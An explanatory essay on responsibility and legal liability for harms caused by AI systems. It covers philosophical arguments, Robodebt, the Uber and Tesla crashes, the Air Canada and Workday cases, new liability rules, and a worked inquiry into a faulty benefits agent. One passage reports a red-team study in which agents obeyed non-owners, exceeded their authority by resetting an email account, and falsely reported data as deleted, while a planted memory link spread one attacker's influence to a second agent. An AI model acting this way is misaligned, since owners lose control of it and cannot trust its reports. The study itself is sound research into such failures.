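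Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not have predicted this attack. The commander sent out the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to be held responsible.

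The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight of, some of the things that learning machines do.
3. The machines themselves cannot be to blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Sparrow adds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. An army could blame the commander regardless, but that would be unjust to her. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so it has to find some moral and legal way of dealing with the responsibility gap.

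If the benefits agent's model stays the same between releases, the agent does not quite fit Matthias's description. But nobody can list in advance what it will do with every claim, so the problem of foresight arises even when a system does not learn during use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise argue that opaque or complicated systems can produce responsibility gaps without learning.

### Whether anyone controls the outcome

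An obvious reply to the premise that nobody has enough control or foresight to be responsible is that somebody decided to use the machine. A commander may not choose each target, but she chooses whether to send the weapon, and so controls whether people face the risk of a wrongful attack. She can also foresee that mistakes will sometimes happen, even if she can't say which. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also focuses on the people in charge, and argues that the military chain of command provides the means to settle who is responsible.

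Matthias accepts that a company might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point" from responsibility for what the lift does on a particular day. He also says that a statistic about how well lifts usually perform does not rule out errors. Both remarks are correct, but an institution that uses a system knowing its error rate has still chosen to expose people to those errors.

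Sparrow concedes more than Matthias does. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict its actions, he thinks whoever orders its use may be responsible for what it does, just as whoever orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His argument applies only to machines that choose their targets in some stronger sense, and he leaves the nature of that choice "somewhat mysterious". The benefits agent seems much closer to the artillery. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the more immediate danger is that commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgment. An agency's managers could do the same.

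This reply narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it. A manager who runs a system answers for the risk she took. But if the risk was worth taking and she did everything reasonable to reduce it, she may have done nothing wrong, and some harm will then be nobody's fault.

### Whether a gap matters

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technologies. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in such gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why anyone should worry about them.

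Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that responsibility gaps occur but deny that they are a moral problem. They compare them to the collapse of a well-built bridge, which society tolerates if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas the standard of care for AI is itself in dispute. That is a serious difficulty for now, though it should shrink as institutions gain experience.

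Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. This has some appeal when a hospital has one bed and two patients with equal claims to it, but much less at the benefits agency, where it would spare officials some discomfort and leave claimants worse off.

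Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The examples below are theirs, and the remedies are ones the benefits agency could use.

| What is missing | Example | Remedy at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | A crash that no individual could predict or prevent | Clear duties and standards of care |
| Reasons that people can give one another | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient | A screen that shows the official the evidence behind each proposal |
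| Reasons for the public | Contractors who could not or would not say why US states' welfare software had failed | A contractual right to the agent's logs and instructions |
| People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | An IT manager who sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern | Training, time and a named duty |

"Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" argues against expecting a technical fix or a new law to close all four gaps. Software's explanations do not help if nobody has time to read them, and a law that guarantees compensation may leave a claimant without any reasons.

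### Taking on responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that when nobody would otherwise be responsible for what a machine does, the holder of a prestigious office should accept responsibility beforehand as a condition of holding the office. They reject the premise that responsibility always requires control, since under their proposal the agreement alone can make someone responsible.

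An agreement of this kind can make it fair to expect the office-holder to explain what happened, put it right and perhaps resign. It is harder to see how it could make her blameworthy for something she could neither foresee nor prevent. Those expectations are also fair only if she had a real choice about agreeing. The head of payments has that choice because she can negotiate the agent's limits before she takes the job, but a new operator who signs a form on her first morning does not. An agency that relied on the operator's signature would be making her a scapegoat.

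*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder case, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper points to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage if its owners do not appear. A court might similarly seize an ownerless agent's funds or software. This could get victims some money, but it would not meet Sparrow's condition for punishment, since the agent need not suffer or understand anything. The ship comparison also gives no reason to sanction the benefits agent, because its provider and deployer are both easy to find.

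Oimann and Tollon (2025) point out in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of this dispute is older than AI. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can be responsible for something outside her control. An institution does not have to wait for them to agree, because in most real failures someone is at least partly responsible.

### Many hands

Large organisations made blame hard to assign long before they used AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a harm, and each contributes too little, or knows too little, to seem to deserve the blame.

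An investigator can tell a responsibility gap from a problem of many hands by asking whether the harm would still have happened if everyone had done their duty. In a real gap it would have, but in a problem of many hands it usually would not, because several people each fell slightly short of their duty.

Asking only what difference each person made can hide who is responsible. Suppose two managers each sign off a bad release, and either signature is enough. If one of them had refused, the release would still have gone ahead, so each manager scores zero on Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution, even though together they released it. An inquiry therefore also has to ask what each person had committed to do.

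### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clear case of many hands, and it used no AI. The government compared benefit records with annual income data from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread her annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claim benefits in the second half and truthfully report no income. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed.

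In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 and traced how the duty to check the scheme's legality had got lost:

- **Lawyers.** In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view, but the department left that advice in draft and carried on.
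- **Officials.** A different department, Human Services, designed and ran the scheme. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not reveal that it relied on averaging, and indicated that no change in the law was needed.
- **The minister.** The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, did not ask why the earlier advice about changing the law had disappeared, and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects this finding.
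- **Appeals.** Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed those rulings nor changed the scheme, and the rulings were not public.
- **The automated process.** Officials had previously done more to check income with employers. The software left that work to the person who received the letter, so often no official had to decide whether the average was true of her.

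None of this supports the gap argument. Anyone who checked the arithmetic could have foreseen the error, lawyers had warned of legal problems, and several people had the power to stop the scheme. The Commission made findings against named individuals and referred some of them to other bodies in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. An inquiry could establish who had known what because it had the power to demand documents and question ministers, but a claimant who received a wrong debt letter could not have done so.

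### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in an automated system a "moral crumple zone" if that person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions", in a passage that The Straits Times quotes. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators who relied on the light made the accident worse, and much of the early blame fell on them instead of on the panel's designers.

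The death of Elaine Herzberg is a more difficult case. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the last few seconds before the impact.

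| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It reclassifies her several times, discarding her earlier movements each time, so it does not predict that she will cross the car's path. |
| 1.2 | It identifies a hazard, then holds back for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. |
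| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel. |

Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Several months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

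The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces. The other factors it listed included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

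In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved some blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have put her phone away. But Uber had assigned one person to watch, for hours, a car that seldom needed her to intervene, and inattention in that job was predictable. As the only person prosecuted, she also took some of the blame that belonged to people who had decided how the car would brake and how many people would sit in it.

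### When agents act on one another

Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents interact. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, shared chat channels and broad control of their own machines. Each had an "owner", the person who set it up and could change its permissions.

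Agents often acted for whoever was talking to them. One reset its email account to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner, then reported that it had deleted the secret, although the data could still be recovered. Another person planted a link in one agent's memory to a "constitution" that he could edit. That agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which extended his influence to an agent he had not tampered with.

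Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault for the email reset. It could be the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software who allowed such broad access, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, but say one cause of the confusion is that an agent can identify its owner only from text that anyone can imitate. The study was designed to find failures, so it shows that they can happen but doesn't measure how often.

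If a benefits agency's AI agent exchanges messages with a tax agency's agent, each institution should record which person or system authorised every request, and verify that authorisation with something stronger than a name in a message. Otherwise, an investigator may see that a payment stopped but never find out who or what authorised stopping it.

### An inquiry into 175 suspended payments

Someone outside both the payments department and the provider should run an inquiry after serious harm. It has three steps:

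1. **Fix the sequence of events from the logs** before interviewing anyone, so that hindsight does not reshape the story. The logs should come from the systems the agent acted on, not from the agent itself.
2. **Ask four questions about each role.** What could this person know at the time? What could she have changed? What duty had she accepted? What was she paid or pressed to do?
3. **Ask what the institution owes**, whether or not anyone is to blame.

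Suppose the faulty "moved abroad" release from the discussion of shutdown controls, which bypassed the official's signature, reached the live system before anyone had rehearsed a stop. The payment system's log records that 100 people lost their payments before the lead operator noticed, another 50 while she tried to reach her manager, 5 while the stop took effect and 20 as the queue emptied.

The inquiry then puts the four questions to each role. The answers are again invented.

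| Role | Could know | Could have prevented | Had accepted | Paid or pressed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's product director | Her team's tests had produced three false "moved abroad" records | All 175, by delaying the release | Testing releases | A delay would have cost the provider a fee |
| Assurance manager | Her summary left out the three failures, but she could have asked for the full results | All 175, by refusing the release | Accepting releases | The head of payments wanted it by Friday |
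| Head of payments | A caseworker had warned her that this route needed no signature | All 175, by closing the route | Setting limits | She had a savings target |
| Lead operator | She saw the unusual count after 20 minutes but was unsure she could act alone | 45, by deciding in one minute instead of ten | Monitoring and stopping the agent | Her manager had criticised her last false alarm |
| The official | Nothing, because the cases never reached her screen | None | Approving suspensions | Nothing relevant |

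The numbers in the third column add up to 570, more than three times the actual harm, because several people could each have prevented the same suspensions. Finding one person at fault therefore does not excuse the others, since blame is not a fixed amount to divide among them.

The product director and the head of payments are the most to blame. Each had a specific warning, the power to act on it, and a financial reason to ignore it. The assurance manager deserves less blame. She should have asked to see the full results, but the provider withheld what she most needed to know. 45 people lost their payments because the operator hesitated, but the agency had left her authority unclear and taught her to fear false alarms. Disciplining her for being closest to the button would make her a moral crumple zone. The official did nothing wrong. The product director and the head of payments both understood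 enough to answer for the failure, so it also meets the tracing condition and there is no responsibility gap.

Suppose the tests had found nothing, the agency had good reasons for leaving the route open, and the payment system had paused automatically after 50 suspensions. Fifty people would still have lost their payments, but perhaps nobody would have been to blame, and the gap argument would be right about that case.

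The agency would still owe those people something. Kiener argues that harm from AI often leaves many people answerable, just as his blameless lorry driver is. He draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

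The benefits agency should restore all the payments the same day and tell each claimant what happened and that she did nothing wrong. The head of payments should sign the apology, because the agency acted under the limits she set. Staff should ask whether the missed payment led to bank charges or rent arrears, and offer to put those right without waiting for a court to award compensation. They also need to trace every copy of the false record. If the agency has already told the housing office that a claimant lives abroad, she could lose her flat even after her payments resume.

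## Finding who is legally liable after harm

The benefits agency can apologise and offer compensation without going to court. A claimant who gets no offer, or thinks the offer is too low, needs a legal claim against a particular party. Each kind of claim has its own conditions, and blameworthy conduct by that party may be neither necessary nor sufficient to meet them.

### Five routes

| Route | Whom it reaches | What the claimant must prove |
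|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any role, but usually the deployer or provider | The party owed her a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates |
| Product liability | The provider, and sometimes the model developer | The product was defective and harmed her; often she need not prove carelessness |
| Liability for others | The employer of the operator or decision-maker | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job |
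| Contract | Whoever made her a promise | The promise, the breach and the resulting loss |
| Review of a public decision | A deployer that is a public body | The decision was unlawful, for instance because the wrong person made it |

The details vary between countries, but people who have lost only money often struggle to win negligence claims, because courts compensate injuries and property damage more readily than purely financial losses. Many courts are also reluctant to impose a duty of care on a public body for how it administers a statute.

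An employer is liable for its staff only when a person has done something wrong. Software is not a legal person, so the claimant has to identify a careless employee or show that the institution itself chose, tested or ran the system carelessly. In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal. An AI agent is not an agent in that sense, but the company that supplies it might be.

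Having a decision reviewed is often the simplest way to get a payment back. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that a Robodebt claim against Deanna Amato was unlawful, and she did not have to prove who had designed the averaging method or that they had been careless. But a successful review usually cancels the decision without compensating the person for the harm it caused in the meantime.

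### The airline that blamed its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused the reduction, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

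In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently made a misleading statement, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal held the airline liable for its own lack of care, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be negligent.

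Missing records also weakened the airline's case. The airline relied on a contract term but didn't produce the contract, so the tribunal rejected that defence. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way before taxes and fees. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

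The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is weak authority for other cases. Hedley (2024), writing for other lawyers, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision offers little help with a system whose faults are harder to see.

### A jury divides fault between driver and manufacturer

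On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance feature in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

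In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share of the compensation, so the victims cannot collect McGee's two-thirds from Tesla.

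Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so that not using it made the product unsafe. The plaintiffs named three missing features: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

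A coalition of business groups supports Tesla's appeal. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), they argue that these features were not standard in 2019, that braking for off-road hazards could cause false stops, and that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. They warn that manufacturers will leave out new safety technology if adding one feature creates a duty to add more.

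The point about false stops is fair, but the argument is weaker for the other two features, because Cadillac had already sold a driver-assistance system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which makes it harder to show that either feature would have prevented the crash, but the jury heard that evidence and still assigned him only two-thirds of the fault.

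Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. If the verdict stands, a user's obvious carelessness will not necessarily excuse a manufacturer that could have designed its product to guard against it. A provider whose screen hides the address a letter went to could face a similar argument, even if the official was also inattentive.

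### Whether a supplier can be the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants through Workday's software. He got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

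In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed this theory to proceed. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated a traditional part of hiring, rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. Mobley alleged that the software did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria. The statutes do not distinguish between delegating a function to software and to a person.

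Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers do not know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. If the supplier could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination but kept his disparate impact claims, which allege that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

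In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) separates suppliers that take part in a decision from those that only provide a tool, such as a database with no scoring. An agent must be subject to the principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, and that employers have one because they can reconfigure features, audit results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract. Workday told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". That statement helps Workday argue that it made no decisions, but on Chang's account it also helps establish that Workday was an agent.

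No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and in June 2026 she let most of the disputed newer claims proceed, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains. More than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse wider class claims. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that did not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

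A benefits claimant could not simply rely on Mobley's theory, because it depends on the words "any agent" in the employment discrimination statutes. But courts in other cases may well ask the same factual question, whether the supplier's system applied the institution's rules or helped make the decision.

### New rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and the model developer can also be liable if its model is a defective component. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer.

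The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. If a third party contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes her the full amount and has to recover the third party's share itself. Under Florida's approach, the victim bears the risk that the third party cannot pay.

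The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself, so someone whose only loss was a month's benefit payment could not claim under it.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with those claims. All Time News' *The EU wants to put companies on the hook for harmful AI* gives the example of rejected job seekers who could have asked a court to make an AI company disclose information about its screening system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend on each country's law and rules on evidence.

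Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument much like the one Air Canada tried. Liability is still not automatic, because the defendant can dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault. A company could therefore still use the foresight part of Matthias's argument.

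The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal, would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is now a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The rule would suit a case in which an agent breaks into another company's computers during an unrelated task. How it would apply to a wrongful suspension of payments is less clear, because the agency wanted the system to stop payments in other cases.

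### What each rule leads companies to do

Liability rules also affect how careful companies are before any harm occurs. Suppose the provider could run a fuller test of a release for €4,000, which would cut the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 2%. A fault would cost other people €80,000. The test would prevent an average of €6,400 in harm, so it is worth running, but the provider gains from it only if it would otherwise have to pay for that harm. The table assumes that a court would treat a provider that ran the test as careful.

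| Rule | Expected payments without the test | With the test | Saving | Worth €4,000 to the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all the harm | €8,000 | €1,600 | €6,400 | Yes |
| Fault, which victims can prove 80% of the time | €6,400 | €0 | €6,400 | Yes |
| Fault, which victims can prove 40% of the time | €3,200 | €0 | €3,200 | No |
| Strict liability, capped at €20,000 | €2,000 | €400 | €1,600 | No |
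| Full insurance at a fixed premium | €0 beyond the premium | €0 beyond the premium | €0 | No |

Strict liability gives the provider a reason to prevent harm even when nobody could prove it was careless. But if the provider always paid, the agency would have less reason to close a risky route in its own payment system. The business groups' warning about innovation is also partly valid, since a manufacturer pays for the accidents its product causes but gets nothing for those it prevents. It is a stronger objection to unpredictable punitive damages than to compensation, which insurers can price more easily.

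**Fault-based liability** works about as well as strict liability if victims can get the evidence. If they can't, it rewards providers for not looking for problems or not recording them. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The RISE Act, another Senate proposal, would shield developers from liability if they publish their models' instructions, test results and known failures. Doctors and lawyers who use the models would remain liable to patients and clients, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Disclosure would help careful professionals, but a doctor could still be held liable for a model's error that she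 had no practical way to detect.

**Compulsory insurance** makes victims more likely to receive compensation. In Britain, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the injured person first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't have to sue a software company. Insurance encourages care only if the premium depends on how careful the policyholder is. In the example, a discount of more than €4,000 for running the test would be enough. Insurers may struggle to set such discounts for new systems because they have few past claims to use.

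**Caps and indemnities** move losses between companies. A cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other's losses. A low cap removes much of the provider's reason to test. It gives the agency more reason to check the release, but that helps only if the agency can find the fault. It is better for each party to indemnify the other for the failures it controls, and for the cap to be well above the likely harm.

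The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would bar courts from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for AI harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. It would also let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer is independently liable, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. The limit on contract terms would encourage developers to test their systems, but the dismissal rule might lead deployers to choose suppliers for their solvency rather than their safety record. The bill lapses in January 2027 if it does not pass.

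### Who pays the 175 claimants

Suppose the faulty "moved abroad" release went live in an EU country in early 2027, and the agency restored all 175 payments. The agency always owed those benefits, so they are not damages and it cannot recover them from the provider. The other losses come to €80,000.

| Loss | Amount | Could the claimant use the new product directive against the provider? |
|---|---|---|
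| Bank charges and late-rent fees for 60 claimants | €3,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Two claimants lose their flats after the housing office acts on the false record | €30,000 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| One claimant develops medically recognised depression | €17,000 | Yes, if the release falls under the directive |
| The agency's cost of tracing and correcting records | €30,000 | No, but the agency can claim under its contract |

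The agency pays first. All 175 claimants can have their suspensions cancelled on review without proving anything about the software, because only the official may order suspensions under the statute and she did not make these decisions. For the €50,000 in further losses, data protection law may be easier to use than negligence. "Moved abroad" was false personal data, and the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of its rules. An organisation responsible for the data avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

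Claimants would gain little by suing individual staff. The lead operator hesitated and the head of payments ignored a warning, but their employer can be held liable for what both did and is much more likely to be able to pay.

The agency can then seek to recover money from the provider, which had found three false "moved abroad" records in testing and left them out of its summary. Suppose their contract required full test results, and a court assigns 60% of the loss to the provider and 40% to the agency. If the agency has paid all €80,000, it should recover €48,000. If the contract capped the provider's liability at €20,000, the agency would bear €60,000 of the loss instead of €32,000. Many legal systems refuse to enforce a cap when the provider has deliberately concealed a problem, so the outcome may depend on who removed the three failures from the summary and why.

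The claimant with depression could instead sue the provider. The provider would owe her the full €17,000 even though the agency contributed to the harm, and could then seek 40%, or €6,800, from the agency. But if the agency had signed the provider's standard terms and promised to indemnify it against every third-party claim, the agency might have to repay the whole sum. The provider would struggle to recover the loss from the model developer, because it released the system after its own tests had revealed the fault.

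| Question | Record that decides it |
|---|---|
| Did the official make the decision? | The payment system's log, which shows no signature |
| Did the provider know of the fault? | The full test results, and earlier drafts of the summary |
| Did the agency know of the route? | The caseworker's warning to the head of payments |
| Does the new directive apply? | The release date, and a description of what changed |
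| What did each claimant lose? | Bank statements, the housing office's letters and medical records |
| Who bears the loss in the end? | The contract, its cap and indemnities, and both insurance policies |

The release date matters because the agency bought the agent before the new directive applied. A minor update probably stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new product.

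The records manager should preserve the agency's logs and demand the provider's logs on the day of the incident, before routine deletion removes them. If either party cannot produce a record it should have kept, a court may assume that the record would have damaged that party's case, as the tribunal did when Air Canada provided no evidence of the fare. The agency should also notify its insurer that day, since a policy may not cover a claim reported late.
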